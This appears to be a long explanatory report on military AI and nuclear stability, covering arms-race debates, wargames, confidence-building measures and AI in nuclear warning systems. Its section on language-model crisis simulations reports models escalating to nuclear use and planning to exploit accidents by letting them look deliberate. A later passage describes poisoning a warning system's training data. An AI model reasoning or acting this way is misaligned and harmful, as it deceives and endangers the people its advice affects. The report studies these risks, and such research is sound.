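This is a good argument against treating superiority as protection from accidents. It does not show that the United States would be safer without superiority, because that depends on how many attacks a weaker military would fail to deter. Danzig did not recommend giving up the pursuit of superiority, but he wanted the military to plan for accidents as seriously as for attacks, to design systems that fail less harmfully and recover quickly, and to help its opponents control their own systems.

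Danzig also saw "little and declining benefit" in keeping humans in the loop, which was Scharre's preferred safeguard. Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018) reported Danzig's warning that by the time a decision reaches the human operator, it is probably too late. He wanted designers to build in safeguards from the start.

Their disagreement is partly about speed. An operator who only supervises Blue's and Red's drones may not understand what is happening until the exchange has gone through several rounds. Danzig is right about such exchanges, but his general claim is too strong for slower operations where a person has time to check the target.

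### How fear of falling behind could weaken safety

Scharre argued in *Foreign Affairs* (2019) that the main danger for each country was that belief in an AI race would prompt every country to deploy unsafe systems, not that it would lose the race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) developed the point by describing the competition as a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure. The others respond, and all may end up worse off.

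In 2016, Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made decisions faster than American forces that still relied on people, even if the machines' decisions were bad. If the United States automated more of its own forces to keep up, its competitors would have a reason to do the same.

The same pressure could shorten testing. Suppose two countries each have a 1 percent chance of a serious accident in the first year with a new system if they test it fully, and a 5 percent chance if they rush. If both rush, the chance of at least one accident rises from about 2 percent to almost 10 percent, and neither country gains a lead. But each may still rush because it expects the other to.

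Scharre's main case was the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 American service members. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an airflow condition called vortex ring state, which later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people.

The case shows that a military will cut tests short under pressure, but it is weak evidence about rivalry because the program manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign competitor. Scharre also mentioned self-driving cars and airliner autopilots, where commercial competition may have contributed to accidents. None of these examples shows a military rushing an AI system into service because it feared another country's AI.

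Scharre had better evidence that militaries accept accidents. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. Commanders treat such losses as a tragic but normal part of preparing to fight, so they may tolerate an unreliable AI system if they consider it valuable.

Slow military bureaucracies don't necessarily protect against haste, because a program can be slow overall and still skip a step that matters for safety. Scharre gave the example of the F-35 fighter, which took 25 years to go from first concept to operational deployment. The Pentagon still started production before the first test flight, a decision that Frank Kendall, its head of acquisition, later called "acquisition malpractice".

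### Whether "arms race" is the right term

Will Roper, the Air Force's head of acquisition, wrote in 2020 of a "digital arms race with China". Scharre thought the term was wrong and dangerous. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which rivals increase their military spending abnormally fast in response to each other. Military budgets had historically grown 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow more than 10 percent and sometimes as much as 25.

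By this measure, military AI was far from a spending race. An outside estimate put the Defense Department's spending on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020 at $5 billion, about 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion. Doubling that amount in a year would have added less than one percentage point to the growth of total military spending. In his later interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, Scharre still rejected the idea of a spending race. By then he put AI's share at roughly 1 percent.

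Another objection to the term "arms race" is that AI is not a weapon. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) compared it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which have many uses. Most private investment in AI has nothing to do with weapons, so including it would raise total investment without making the competition an arms race.

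These objections are correct about spending, but Wallace's test almost guarantees a finding of no arms race. Software is cheap compared with ships and missiles, so two countries could compete as hard as possible over military AI without increasing their budgets by 10 percent. Scharre himself accepted that they might have an arms race in speed, as predators and prey evolve to run faster without either gaining an advantage. Low spending is therefore no evidence that militaries will test their systems properly.

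How governments describe competition in AI could still affect safety. Scharre advised them to avoid claims about an AI arms race because these give other countries a reason to hurry. This advice is hard to follow while also warning honestly about accidents. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president, predicted that Russia and China would probably deploy less thoroughly tested systems than the United States. The commission wanted to draw attention to the danger of accidents, but an official who fears falling behind could read the prediction as a reason to test less.

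### RAND's wargame

Since no war between autonomous forces has taken place, researchers have used games to study how one might escalate. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues, reported on a wargame in which human players commanded forces with crewed and uncrewed systems and could choose how much autonomy to give them.

Players changed these settings to show resolve, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Together, these findings suggest that if a government gives its weapons more freedom to fire as a warning, it also leaves itself less time to reconsider.

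Crewed systems seemed better than uncrewed ones for deterrence, probably because an enemy risks a stronger response by sinking a ship with sailors aboard than by sinking an empty one. Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those showing that an opponent wants to de-escalate. For example, a pilot might see a ship turning away as an offer to stop, while software might register only that the ship was still within range.

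One game can show how escalation might happen, but not how likely it is. The same players might have escalated without autonomous systems, and a different group might have used those systems and still avoided conflict. A game's designers also decide how its machines behave, so their expectations can affect the result. According to RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong had designed wargames about the dangers of trusting AI too much. Her team called the study exploratory and recommended more games with other scenarios.

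A stronger design would repeat the game and change one condition at random. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, did this in early 2023. Its paper *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games for people with at least ten years of national security experience. The researchers varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI, which let them separate the effect of that knowledge from differences between players. Such experts are hard to recruit, which limits the number of games.

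### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can run many more wargames if AI systems replace human players. They have mostly used language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from enormous amounts of text. Researchers also study the models themselves, since militaries may ask the models for advice. In *The Machine Beneath*, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three serving American officers, had already imagined a flash war without fully autonomous weapons. In their fictional story, Chinese and American leaders authorize a limited nuclear exchange themselves, which illustrates how AI could speed up a war without having permission to fire.

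In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, copies of one model governed eight invented countries for 14 days. Each day the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. One scenario started with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with no conflict.

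All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even in the neutral scenario. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. One of the five, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, was not representative of models in public use. Rivera and colleagues warned that their instructions to the models probably affected the results.

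Escalation by a model means little unless we know what people would do in the same situation, so Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a 2024 study of a US–China crisis. In later studies, Payne described the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues wrote only that they can be more aggressive. Both later studies reported that changes to the scenario affected the models' choices.

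In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied longer confrontations between newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Each had to choose before seeing what the other did.

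At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. Each model made 14 appearances, 12 in games against the other two models and two from playing both sides of a game against itself, so the percentages below are out of 14.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of a strategic nuclear threat | Reached all-out nuclear war |
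|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model ever chose any of the eight concession options, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, usually after showing restraint, but won six of eight with one. A test without a deadline would have made it look much safer than it was.

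Payne's simulation also included accidents. Occasionally, the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew the change was unintended. Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games and caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars, although the model had already chosen extreme actions. In one case, it had ordered a series of nuclear strikes on military targets, which it described as strictly limited, and the program turned them into an all-out attack.

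The models did not always set out to correct a false impression after an accident. After one of its own accidents, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it unpredictable and that it could use this. Gemini planned to exploit an accident in the same way. These are single examples, but they show that a player may see an advantage in letting an accident look deliberate.

### Why the simulations disagree

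In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) found much less escalation. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Their models played two nuclear powers with a border dispute. In the first version, the models tested nuclear weapons as a show of force but avoided war. In the second, one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war. Widespread nuclear use began only in the third version, when League and Dawson told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

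League and Dawson suggested that escalation in these games may come from the goals that designers set rather than from the models. Payne's scenarios are consistent with this, since some set deadlines and one told a player that its opportunity might not come again. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Because they also let the models write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, they could not tell which difference from Payne's design mattered. They proposed testing both differences with a few hundred runs of a single model.

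In the largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 9,514 questions five times each, producing about 380,000 answers. About half of the 151 scenarios concerned escalation. In these, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers, but recommended a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use, whereas the earlier Claude model in Payne's study used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games.

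Part of the gap between 2 percent and 95 percent arises because one study counted answers and the other counted games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 choices between the two players. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 percent of games (1 − 0.98^31) would include at least one. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as deadlines, the models, or how each player reacted to the other's last move.

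Jensen and colleagues' most useful finding for a military adviser is that the answers were inconsistent. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear response in others. An official who asked only once might never learn that the same model would give the opposite advice if asked again.

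Small changes in a test can also reverse a result. In Jensen and colleagues' study, the models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea (31 percent) and least often when advising the United States (10 percent). *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on foreign policy in general in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States. Some differences may be reasonable because countries have different nuclear policies, but neither result supports a general claim that models favor one country.

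These experiments are good evidence that language models can escalate and that their advice depends heavily on the situation and the wording, but poor evidence of how likely a real war is. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', and their multiple-choice questions left out ordinary moves such as consulting allies or asking for more information. Payne's models had full control of their countries, with no generals or diplomats to object. A real leader might reject a model's advice, although evidence on automation bias shows that people don't always do so.

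### Agreements to contain accidents

Confidence-building measures are steps rivals take to avoid a war neither wants, even if they have little trust in each other. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* traces these measures to the Cold War and gives as examples dialogue, shared norms and agreements on human involvement in early-warning systems.

In 2021 Scharre recommended joint declarations, codes of conduct and voluntary openness about how militaries test AI. He thought expensive steps, such as paying for safety research and test facilities, might be more convincing than words, since a government loses nothing by falsely claiming to test its weapons carefully.

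Danzig dealt more directly with what happens after an accident, proposing that rivals agree on ways to report accidents and on common plans for responding. But rivals would have to believe the reports. Scharre noted that during the false alarm of 1983, the Soviets could have called Washington on the hotline to ask whether it had launched missiles. A denial would have meant little, because the United States would also have denied a real attack.

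A recording of what a weapon detected and why it fired could support such a denial. The Defense Science Board proposed such a "black box" for autonomous systems. Leys doubted it would help much once a malfunction had led to a conflict. It could still help in the hours between an incident and a government's decision to retaliate, if the weapon's owner was willing to show a rival how it worked.

Rules for encounters are meant to prevent incidents. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, based on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. The two navies agreed to avoid collisions, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks on each other's ships. A version for autonomous systems might require drones to keep a minimum distance from foreign vessels, broadcast their identity,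 and wait for human approval before returning fire.

Under the last rule, Blue's drones would fire no shots automatically, so the product of the two ratios would be zero and the automatic exchange would end with Red's ten accidental shots. Blue could adopt this rule alone, but it would risk losing its drones to a deliberate attack. An agreement would reduce that risk by making Red's drones less likely to keep firing. The agreement would help most in a crisis before fighting starts, since neither side would be likely to follow it in a war.

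### The difficulty of verifying limits on software

Arms control would go further and prohibit or limit certain weapons. According to Rodriguez's summary, Scharre considered a complete ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic because militaries have strong reasons to want them. Even governments that wanted a limit would have trouble checking whether others obeyed it because, as Scharre pointed out in 2021, AI systems are harder to count than ships or ballistic missiles.

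Inspectors can count the launchers at a missile base, but they may not be able to tell by looking at drones whether every attack requires human approval. A drone that waits for approval can look exactly like one that does not, since the difference may be a single setting. The owner could also show inspectors the permitted version and install another after they leave.

Access to the software would help only partly. Inspectors could read the rule that requires approval, but they would still have to confirm that the same software was on every drone and stayed there. The owner would also have good reason to refuse access, because a rival who studied the software could look for security flaws and predictable behavior to exploit. And if the software used machine learning, inspectors could not determine how the drone would behave in every situation by reading it.

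A treaty would be easier to verify if it limited things other countries can observe, such as the number of armed drones in an area, the weapons they carry or how close they come to a border. Such limits would not prove that a person approves each attack, but they would reduce the harm a faulty system could do. Rules for encounters are also easier to verify than a ban on autonomy, because a ship's radar can show that a foreign drone has come too close, whatever software the drone is running.

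## How AI could raise the risk of nuclear war without controlling the weapons

A flash war would require weapons that can fire without approval. In their 2018 paper for RAND, Geist and Lohn wrote that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if no government ever allowed such weapons, by changing what leaders believe about the safety of their own missiles or about what an enemy is doing.

Lohn and Geist (2018) argued in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* that stability is harder to keep with so many nuclear rivals. In the 1970s, four of the five declared nuclear powers aimed their weapons mainly at the fifth, the Soviet Union. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and their rivalries overlap. For example, if the United States learns to track North Korea's missile trucks, Russia and China may start to worry about their own.

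### Three workshops and three camps

Many of the participants in the first of the paper's three workshops, at RAND's office in Santa Monica, were RAND researchers. They started from four imagined futures:

- The New START arms control treaty collapses, and Russia gains a significant lead over the United States in long-range nuclear weapons by the early 2030s.
- China gradually expands its arsenal until it matches those of the United States and Russia.
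- Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian force withdraw.
- A collapsing North Korean government attacks South Korea, Japan and China and devastates the region.

The participants filled in the details of each country's forces and looked for uses of AI that might interest that country. Geist and Lohn assumed that weapons in 2040, the end of the period considered, would resemble those already in development, because militaries buy slowly, but that AI could change much faster. The group seemed to agree that advanced AI would be destabilizing in a standoff, although some expected a stabilizing technology to emerge for every destabilizing one. The starting point probably influenced this result, because all four futures involved a worsening conflict. A group that began with calmer futures might have found more uses of AI that reduce the danger.

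Parts of the first two futures have since moved closer to reality. New START has expired, and China is on course to expand its arsenal from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035, according to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026).

At the second workshop, in San Francisco, seven participants said they worked in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither. A group of mostly nuclear specialists thought AI could find an enemy's hidden missiles. Another group disagreed, including a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, a technique in which one neural network learns to produce fakes that fool another. This group expected countries to protect their missiles by fooling the enemy's software in a similar way.

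The third workshop, in Arlington, Virginia, brought together eight nuclear specialists, five people who worked on AI, mostly in policy, and two others who knew how the military buys weapons. When Geist and Lohn asked how to protect American missiles from an AI-assisted search, the participants suggested attacking the enemy's sensors and communications rather than the AI.

Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions they heard into three camps:

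| Camp | Could AI find hidden missile launchers? | Should AI advise leaders in a crisis? |
|---|---|---|
| Complacents | No. There are too few data, and decoys are too hard to tell from real launchers. | The question hardly arises, because a machine that could interpret a nuclear crisis could outperform people at almost anything. |
| Alarmists | Perhaps, and even a system that barely works would frighten a rival. | No. Algorithms should have no part in nuclear decisions. |
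| Subversionists | Only until the other side learns to fool it, which could restore stability. | It would be risky, because an enemy who expects to fool the adviser might attack. |

The paper does not report how many participants belonged to each camp, and Geist and Lohn suspected that Complacents were underrepresented. Participants agreed that AI had significant potential to upset nuclear stability by 2040, but the paper gives no probability estimates, so this could mean a 1 percent chance or a 50 percent chance. Readers also cannot tell whether the added danger would outweigh the benefits the paper describes.

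Geist and Lohn concentrated on futures in which AI improves greatly but still makes mistakes, and left aside those in which AI stalls for a long time or becomes superintelligent. This was a sensible choice, since AI has advanced quickly since 2018 and still makes mistakes.

### The launcher model

Accurate weapons can destroy a missile in a fixed silo, so Russia and China rely heavily on missiles that move by road or rail for their second-strike forces. The United States tried to use AI to find such launchers as early as the late 1980s. The Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment was meant to turn reconnaissance data on Soviet launchers into targeting plans for bomber crews, but the AI of the time was not good enough.

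RAND researchers later modeled the problem by combining the limits of sensors and image processing with the speed and destructive radius of different weapons. They found that even perfect knowledge of a launcher's position goes out of date while the weapon is in flight. If the flight took ten minutes, an attacker would need three 475-kiloton W88 warheads or five 100-kiloton W76 warheads to be confident of destroying one launcher. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby would be enough. From closer still, with flight times of a few minutes, conventional weapons might work. Geist and Lohn considered this especially destabilizing, because a threat to attack without nuclear weapons is much easier to believe.

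RAND has not published the model, so outsiders cannot check its assumptions, but a simplified calculation shows why time matters. If a launcher can drive at speed *v* in any direction, then after time *t* it could be anywhere in a circle of area π(*vt*)². Doubling either the speed or the delay quadruples the area. The table assumes a launcher that drives at 30 kilometers an hour and a weapon that destroys anything within 2.5 kilometers.

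| Time since the last sighting | Area the launcher could be in | Weapons needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20 square kilometers | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 79 square kilometers | 7 |
| 20 minutes | 314 square kilometers | More than 16 |

AI could make mobile missile launchers easier to hit by finding them faster. Suppose analysts need 20 minutes to find a launcher in a satellite picture and the attacking missile needs another ten to arrive. A launcher moving at 30 kilometers per hour could by then be anywhere in an area of about 707 square kilometers. Software that found it instantly would reduce the area to about 79 square kilometers, a ninth as much. The attacker would still need many warheads, weapons based nearby, or weapons that can correct their course in flight, because the software could not make the missile fly faster. These numbers are not RAND's, and a real launcher that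 has to stay on roads would be easier to hit.

Geist and Lohn suggested verifiable arms control agreements not to base suitable weapons within a certain distance of a rival's launchers. Submarines would be the hardest to check, because navies design them to approach unseen.

### Whether a disarming strike is realistic

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better sensors and more accurate weapons were making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) replied that AI was unlikely to make arsenals vulnerable enough for a first strike to be attractive. They questioned the assumption that satellites passing every 24 minutes, together with drones and other aircraft, could follow every mobile launcher. A launcher moving at 30 kilometers an hour can travel 12 kilometers between passes, and its crew can also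 hide it or put out decoys.

An attacker would also have to destroy all the launchers, because a single surviving missile could destroy a city. Suppose there are 100 launchers, and each attack has a 95 percent chance of success. On average five launchers would survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. Even with a 99 percent chance for each launcher, the attacker would destroy them all only 37 percent of the time.

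Submarines are harder to find than trucks. Horowitz and colleagues wrote that an attacker would have to detect a submarine, establish that it carries nuclear missiles, fix its position, and track it until a weapon arrives, which could take hours or days. If each of these four steps has a 90 percent chance of success, the chance of destroying four submarines at sea is 0.9^16, or about 19 percent. Cheap underwater drones would help less than some writers hoped, because their sensors have a short range, their batteries run down, and they cannot easily send data through water.

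Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020), in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, agreed that missile submarines would remain very hard to find in the open ocean. They were more concerned about narrow passages, where drones could wait for submarines to come through. They thought this could worry China, France, India and Britain, which have few missile submarines. Horowitz and colleagues wrote that only Chinese and British submarines had to use such passages to reach their main targets, and that both countries had ways to compensate.

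The drones could raise tensions even if they never found a submarine. In a scenario from one of SIPRI's workshops, Russian sensors detect an unknown underwater object near the naval base at Murmansk. Russia puts its naval and air forces on high alert, and the United States notices and does the same. The object is a surveillance drone that an American ally has lost control of without telling anyone. In a real incident in December 2016, China seized an American underwater drone and returned it about a week later, without serious damage to relations. But that happened in peacetime, and China knew what it had seized.

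### Why doubt may be enough

These calculations should discourage a would-be attacker, but they may not reassure the country that owns the launchers. That country does not know how well the enemy's software works, and missile defenses might stop the few missiles it has left. Even if five surviving launchers out of 100 are enough to deter an attacker, their owner may still feel unsafe.

This is the central argument of the 2018 paper, and Horowitz and colleagues accepted it despite their doubts about the technology. A government that fears for its missiles may build more of them, keep them on higher alert or let lower-ranking officers launch them. Each step makes an accident or a hasty launch more likely.

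Geist and Lohn went further and suggested that a nearly effective tracking system might be more dangerous than one that already works. Uncertainty could make a crisis worse, since one side may wonder whether to fire its missiles before it loses them while the other sees a chance to strike that will last only minutes. But a reliable system would remove a country's ability to retaliate, and it is hard to see why that would be safer.

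Russia's behavior offers some evidence that fear of a disarming strike changes nuclear forces. Russia had once planned to give up large silo-based missiles with several warheads, but later developed a new one, the Sarmat. Geist and Lohn linked this decision to fears that mobile missiles might not be safe from attack, and explained Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone in a similar way. Since missiles in silos might not survive an attack either, Russian leaders would be under pressure to launch them while enemy missiles were still in the air.

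At its reported top speed of 70 knots, that drone would take about 41 hours to travel from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, to New York. Horowitz and colleagues pointed out that if Russia could not recall it, it would still be on its way while diplomats tried to end the war. AI's role in Russia's decisions is less clear. President Vladimir Putin presented the drone as an answer to American missile defenses, and Russia would have had reason to fear those defenses and accurate conventional weapons even without progress in AI.

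In a later book, *Deterrence under uncertainty*, Geist argued that AI could have a huge effect on deterrence even if it never made retaliatory forces vulnerable. Karadeniz (2025), in a review with the same title, reports Geist's view that countries can still avoid detection by moving, hiding in complex surroundings and creating ambiguity, and that total awareness is unattainable. The book is therefore firmer about the limits of tracking than the 2018 paper, which described it as plausible that tracking would soon work well enough to worry Russia and China. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, counted Geist among the more cautious writers in a debate with a lot of hype.

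Recent progress in AI does not obviously refute him. Better software can search more pictures in less time, but the pictures will not show a truck that has driven into a tunnel, and a rival can use the same software to design better decoys. Still, the faster AI improves, the harder it becomes for a government to be sure that a rival has not secretly solved the problem.

### Advice about a war that has never happened

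AI could also mislead leaders through decision support systems, which advise them but have no connection to the launchers. Geist and Lohn thought that by 2040 AI might play parts of military wargames better than any human, and that commanders would then trust its suggestions at least as much as those of human advisers. Some workshop participants were convinced that leaders would never accept such advice, while others could easily imagine it. The difference seemed to depend on age, which suggested that the leaders of 2040 would be more willing to accept AI advice.

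The language models used in recent crisis simulations are a crude version of this adviser, and they arrived earlier than expected. They give nuclear advice to anyone who asks, but the advice often changes when the question is repeated.

Geist and Lohn worried that AI's success in everyday tasks would create unjustified trust in it. A program that plans driving routes can learn from millions of trips, but no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and no two countries have ever fired them at each other. Simulations and exercises could supply some of the missing data. Geist and Lohn also point out that human advisers have never seen a nuclear war either.

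Horowitz and colleagues were more pessimistic about software meant to warn of a surprise attack. Engineers cannot write reliable rules for it, because even experts do not know which signs would come before an attack. Machine learning can find unusual activity, but it cannot establish what a foreign leader has decided. A country preparing to strike first may also look much like one preparing to respond to an attack it fears.

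A good peacetime record would be little evidence that a warning system could detect an attack. A program that had answered "no attack" every day since the bombing of Nagasaki would have been right more than 29,000 times in a row, even though it could never detect one. Horowitz and colleagues warned that leaders may nevertheless come to trust a system that has never been wrong.

An enemy would also try to deceive the adviser. It could hack the system or tamper with its training data. It could even corrupt the data without touching a computer, for example by moving its missile units in the same way every autumn until the software learned to treat this as a routine exercise, and then attacking during the next one. Or it could look for a combination of troop movements and public statements that leads a fully trained system to the wrong conclusion. Geist and Lohn feared that an enemy who believed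 it had found such a trick might risk a first strike.

But the enemy could not rehearse the trick on the real system, and failure would bring nuclear retaliation. The trick would also gain it little if the victim had submarines at sea, which could retaliate after the missiles had landed. The danger is greatest for a country that has to launch on warning because few of its weapons would survive an attack.

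### False alarms before machine learning

False alarms in Cold War warning systems show how people have dealt with a machine's mistakes. Boulanin and colleagues recount three cases, including one on 9 November 1979, when computers at three American command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, and interceptor aircraft went on alert. Officers then checked the original satellite and radar data, found no sign of an attack and canceled the alert. A simulated attack had somehow got into the live warning display.

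On 3 June 1980, a single failed chip caused American computers to report another attack, but the number of missiles they showed kept changing. Missile and bomber crews again went on alert until officers looked at the original data.

The third case is the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, the satellite system reported five American missiles. A siren sounded, a red screen flashed "launch", and the system gave its confidence as "highest". Stanislav Petrov and his team compared the report with other information but could not tell whether it was true, and Petrov put the odds at about 50–50. It made no sense to him that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

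The American officers had separate data that contradicted the computers. Petrov had no such data and relied on his understanding of how people start wars, which the software lacked. A government cannot count on an officer having such good judgment. A different officer might have reported an attack, although his superiors would still have had to decide how to respond.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how AI could improve a warning system. Suppose the current system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm once every 1,000 days on average, and a better system, with AI, raises one only every 100,000 days. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million in quiet times and one in 1,000 in a severe crisis. The table shows how likely an alarm is to be real.

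| | Older system | System with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet times | 0.1% | 9% |
| Severe crisis | 50% | 99% |

The better system gives leaders far fewer chances to make a terrible mistake. Yet an alarm in quiet times would still be false 10 times out of 11, and officers who had never seen the system fail would be more inclined to believe the alarm. In a crisis, they would have good reason to believe any alarm, so a false one would be extremely dangerous. The system's confidence would not help them judge an alarm, because it does not reflect how likely an attack is.

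Participants in SIPRI's workshops disagreed about whether machine learning could cause a new Petrov incident. Some expected officers to trust an improved system too much because of automation bias. A Russian expert answered that false alarms "actually happen all the time", and that governments with weapons on alert have learned not to act on a report from a single system. Others doubted that a poor or frightened country would be so careful.

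The Russian expert's safeguard would not protect against a common-mode failure, which could happen if two warning systems used the same model or learned from the same simulated attacks. Boulanin and colleagues therefore recommended several types of sensors, different recognition algorithms, and trained people to verify the results. Horowitz and colleagues made the simpler suggestion that Petrov's screen could have displayed what the satellite had measured, a flash, instead of an interpretation, a missile strike. Petrov would then have had to interpret the flash himself, which takes time but makes it easier to consider other explanations.

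### A Soviet computer that confirmed its users' fears

During the Cold War, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, developed a computer program that advised leaders on nuclear strategy. The program, known as VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack", compared American and Soviet strength. It was supposed to identify when Soviet leaders would have to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority.

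Horowitz and colleagues, drawing on a 1990 American intelligence review, described how the program went wrong. Intelligence officers tended to send in reports that matched their leaders' existing belief that the United States was seeking the ability to strike first. The program processed these reports and produced results that seemed to confirm the belief. Most of the leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made them more willing to trust its results. Their fears peaked in 1983 during Able Archer, a NATO command exercise, when Moscow allegedly put forces on higher readiness in case the exercise was cover for a real attack.

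It is hard to say how much the program added, because the leaders were already afraid and human analysts who read the same slanted reports might have reached the same conclusion. The case still shows that an advisory program can be dangerous without a technical malfunction. More advanced AI would not solve the problem if officials still sent it only what their superiors wanted to hear. A language model could make it worse by presenting a conclusion drawn from bad data in a fluent, convincing report.

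### Which countries have reason to automate

Horowitz and colleagues proposed that a country's willingness to automate its nuclear forces depends on how secure it feels. A government confident of surviving an attack gains little from reacting faster, so it has no need to accept new risks. A government that expects to lose its missiles or leaders in the first minutes may accept a risky automated system if the alternative is being unable to retaliate.

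The main example is a Soviet system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Former Soviet officers gave differing accounts of it, and some denied that it ever became operational. In most accounts, officials would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, it would check whether it could still reach the General Staff in Moscow. If it could not, and no order to stop arrived within a set time, it would pass the authority to launch to officers in a deep bunker. They could send up rockets that would transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

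The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system could not have deterred the United States. Its purpose was apparently to calm Soviet leaders, who would have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning if they knew that retaliation was certain even after their deaths. Perimeter fits the theory, since the Soviet leadership feared a sudden attack on itself. But the Soviet Union reportedly considered a fully automatic version and rejected it, which suggests a limit to the theory.

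SIPRI's researchers reached similar conclusions about several countries. The table combines their judgments with those of Horowitz and colleagues.

| Country | Reason to automate | Reason for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Weak, because it is confident that it could retaliate | Commanders want crews aboard nuclear bombers |
| Russia | Fear of American missile defenses and precision weapons | Some official statements value human control |
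| China | Fear that its warning systems would miss a surprise attack | It does not keep its weapons on permanent alert |
| North Korea | Fear of an attack that kills its leaders | Little is known about its AI or its intentions |

China and the United States could use the same warning software but set it differently. A more sensitive system misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms. American officials worry most about false alarms, while Chinese officials, according to Horowitz and colleagues, worry more about missing a real attack, so they might choose a more sensitive setting. A secure second-strike force would make this choice less urgent, since a country that can retaliate later loses less by missing a warning.

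The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. Boulanin and colleagues cited both *A Stable Nuclear Future?* and the RAND paper, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a private foundation, helped fund both studies. The theory also rests on very few cases, because only nine countries have nuclear weapons and most reveal almost nothing about how they would launch them.

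The clearest public proposal for automation came from the United States, which supposedly has the least reason to automate. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes two American writers, Lowther and McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the country might need an automated response system based on AI. They were not speaking for the government, and Boulanin and colleagues treated them as an exception among experts. But their proposal shows that people within one country can disagree about how secure it is, so new leaders could judge its security differently.

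A government might also automate retaliation as a threat, since an enemy might not dare to attack if nobody could stop the response. Horowitz and colleagues compared this to a game of chicken in which a driver tears out the steering wheel. That works only if the other driver sees it happen, and an enemy can't see software. In 2026, however, Schwartz and Horowitz argued that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. If so, even a country with a secure second-strike force might have a reason to automate.

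### How AI could make nuclear war less likely

Geist and Lohn devoted a section to AI's possible benefits, including more reliable warning systems that would reduce the danger of responding to a false alarm. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), Depp and Scharre also expected that AI could reduce nuclear risk through better warning and more resilient second-strike forces, but they warned that its improper use in nuclear operations could have "world-ending effects".

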